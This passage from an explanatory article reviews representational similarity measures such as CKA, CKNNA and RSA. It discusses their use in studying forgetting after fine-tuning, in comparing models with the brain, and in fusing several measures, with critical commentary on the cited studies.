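Researchers also use these measures to find out how further training changes a model's internal representations. In supervised fine-tuning, a language model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. Either method can make the model worse at things it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

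*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open language model, on new tasks (mathematics, science questions and tool use). Reinforcement learning left performance on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new tasks but substantially reduced performance on the unrelated benchmarks.

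One test of whether fine-tuning had also changed the representations compared the base model with its fine-tuned versions on random paragraphs from Wikipedia. Similarity to the base model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, although the two fine-tuned models had similar accuracy on the new task. The figure caption calls the measure CKA, but the text explains that it is CKNNA. CKNNA compares only close neighbours, so the score of 0.56 doesn't mean that the overall arrangement of the paragraphs changed by as much. Linear CKA between the base model and the supervised fine-tuned model could be much higher if the largest components survived and only the finer detail changed.

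The formula printed in *RL's Razor* also differs from the one above because it restricts the denominator, like the numerator, to shared neighbours. If Shenfeld and colleagues computed it that way, neighbours lost in fine-tuning would drop out of the score instead of lowering it. The score of 0.56 would then describe changes among pairs that stayed close and couldn't be compared with CKNNA scores from the convergence studies.

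A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so the units of the two models still largely correspond and a researcher can compare them directly, unlike those of separately trained networks. For this comparison, it is a drawback that many similarity measures ignore rotations. If fine-tuning rotated the activations of one layer and the next layer's weights didn't adjust, the outputs would change, but linear CKA, Procrustes similarity and CKNNA would all remain at 1.

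Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether changes in activations predict forgetting, but only in a small three-layer network. They trained it to recognise clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, then continued training on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing. For each candidate predictor, they fitted a quadratic curve and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

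| Predictor of forgetting | R² |
|---|---|
| Change in output probabilities (KL divergence from the base model) | 0.96 |
| Change in activations, Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
| Change in activations, sum of absolute differences | 0.52 |
| Change in weights, sum of absolute differences | 0.34 |

The KL divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's output probabilities have moved from those of the base model. Computed only on the new task, it predicted forgetting among the language models with an R² of 0.71. Changes in activations predicted forgetting less well, partly because the same amount of change went with different amounts of forgetting under different training methods. The experiment used plain distances between activations, so CKNNA might have done better or worse. Still, the experiment suggests that researchers checking for changes in behaviour should look at the outputs first.

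Ding and colleagues tested more directly whether similarity scores reveal changed behaviour. They compared 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT, and the scores tracked the copies' failures on misleading sentences moderately well. But BERT is much smaller than current language models, and in this test it classified sentences instead of writing text, so the result may not apply to them.

### Comparisons with the brain

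*Conclusions about Neural Network to Brain Alignment are Profoundly Impacted by the Similarity Measure* (Soni, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024) found that the model most similar to the brain by one measure may not be the most similar by another. However, *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* repeated its main analyses with other measures and got consistent results.

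The study compared fMRI recordings from eight people looking at photographs of natural scenes with 17 vision models, which received the photographs, and 14 language models, which received captions. For each region of the cortex and each model, it computed the Pearson correlation between the region's RDM and each layer's RDM, and kept the layer with the strongest correlation. Vision models matched three groups of regions especially well: the early visual cortex, a ventral group involved in processing the layout of scenes, and a lateral group that responds to people and animals. Language models matched mainly the lateral group.

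The pattern stayed the same when the researchers replaced Pearson correlation with Spearman correlation or CKA. The measures could have disagreed, because CKA gives more weight to dominant components and the three groups of regions depend on such components to different degrees. The researchers extracted the main dimension that the eight people's RDMs shared within each group of regions. In the lateral group, this dimension separated images with people or animals from the rest. Removing the main dimension reduced agreement between people by 30.4% in the lateral group, 8.0% in the early visual cortex and 3.7% in the ventral group. CKA and RSA would therefore be most likely to differ in the lateral regions, where a single dimension matters most.

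In the early and ventral regions, the correlations between the language models' representations and the brain's were near zero or negative. A negative correlation means that images far apart in the brain's representation tend to have captions close together in the model's. CKA alone would have shown only a low score, because it can't be negative.

These results are compatible with those of Soni and colleagues, because the two studies address different questions. The scene study maps where in the cortex a group of models matches well, and the differences between regions are large. Ranking individual models can depend on much smaller differences, so two measures that give similar maps of the cortex could still rank two similar models differently. The scene study also compared closely related measures: both versions of RSA use the same RDMs, and CKA is a centred form of RSA. Their agreement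 is therefore little evidence of what results regression or a measure that matches units would give.

The choice of images made more difference than the choice among these measures. In a second data set, with natural scenes, the lateral and ventral routes were visible again, but less clearly. In a third, with photographs of single objects, the lateral route didn't emerge as a separate system. Leaving out images with people or animals from the original data also made the lateral route less distinct, and it greatly reduced the agreement between participants in the lateral regions. The data sets also differed in the task and the quality of the recordings, and the second had only four participants and the third only three, so the images may not fully explain the differences.

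### Combining the measures

If each measure detects something different, a combination might describe a network better than any one of them. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) combined measures using similarity network fusion, a method from biology for combining several kinds of molecular data. They applied it to 35 vision models from the six families in their 2025 comparison.

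Each measure first gives a table of similarities between the 35 models. The method turns each table into a network whose links are strongest between similar models. It then updates the networks repeatedly. If P is the network for one measure and S contains only each model's links to its five nearest neighbours by that measure, the main step of an update is

P ← S P̄ Sᵀ,

where P̄ is the average of the other measures' networks. Two models thus get a strong link if the other measures strongly link their neighbours. Links that several measures support grow stronger, while weak links that appear in only one tend to fade. The average of the final networks gives one fused similarity for each pair of models.

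Wu and colleagues used d′ to measure how well the families separate:

| Measure | d′ |
|---|---|
| Fused similarity | 12.42 |
| RSA, with Pearson correlation | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Linear CKA, which was missing from the 2025 comparison, does about as well as RSA here, which is unsurprising because the two measures are closely related.

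The fused score is three times as high as that of the best single measure, but it is harder to interpret because d′ can rise without any new information. Suppose the similarities are 0.8 and 0.9 within families, and 0.5 and 0.6 between them. The means differ by 0.3 and the standard deviations are 0.05, so d′ is 6. If the values become 0.95 and 0.96 within families, and 0.04 and 0.05 between them, d′ rises to 182. Yet the four similarities are in the same order, and both sets of values separate the families perfectly. Fusion has a similar effect because it raises the similarity between models with common neighbours and lowers the rest. It also uses five neighbours, close to the average family size of about six, which may help raise the score.

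Wu and colleagues found that averaging the measures didn't bring the same benefit as fusing them, so the fusion step matters. But averaging doesn't sharpen the groups as fusion does, so this comparison can't separate the value of combining measures from the effect of sharpening. A better test would apply the same kind of update to RSA alone, or use a score that depends only on the order of the similarities, such as the AUC from the 2025 comparison. The same caution applies to their fMRI results, where fusion separated regions of the visual cortex with a d′ of 21.45, nearly five times that of the best single measure.

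The fused similarities are perhaps more useful for finding groups that nobody defined in advance. When Wu and colleagues clustered models by these similarities, self-supervised ResNets were grouped with self-supervised transformers rather than with the supervised ResNets that share their architecture. ConvNeXt and Swin, the two hybrid designs, were grouped with models that had learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images. However, a fused score doesn't show whether two models are close because of their geometry, their individual units or the information a linear readout can extract. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the separate measures are still needed to determine this.
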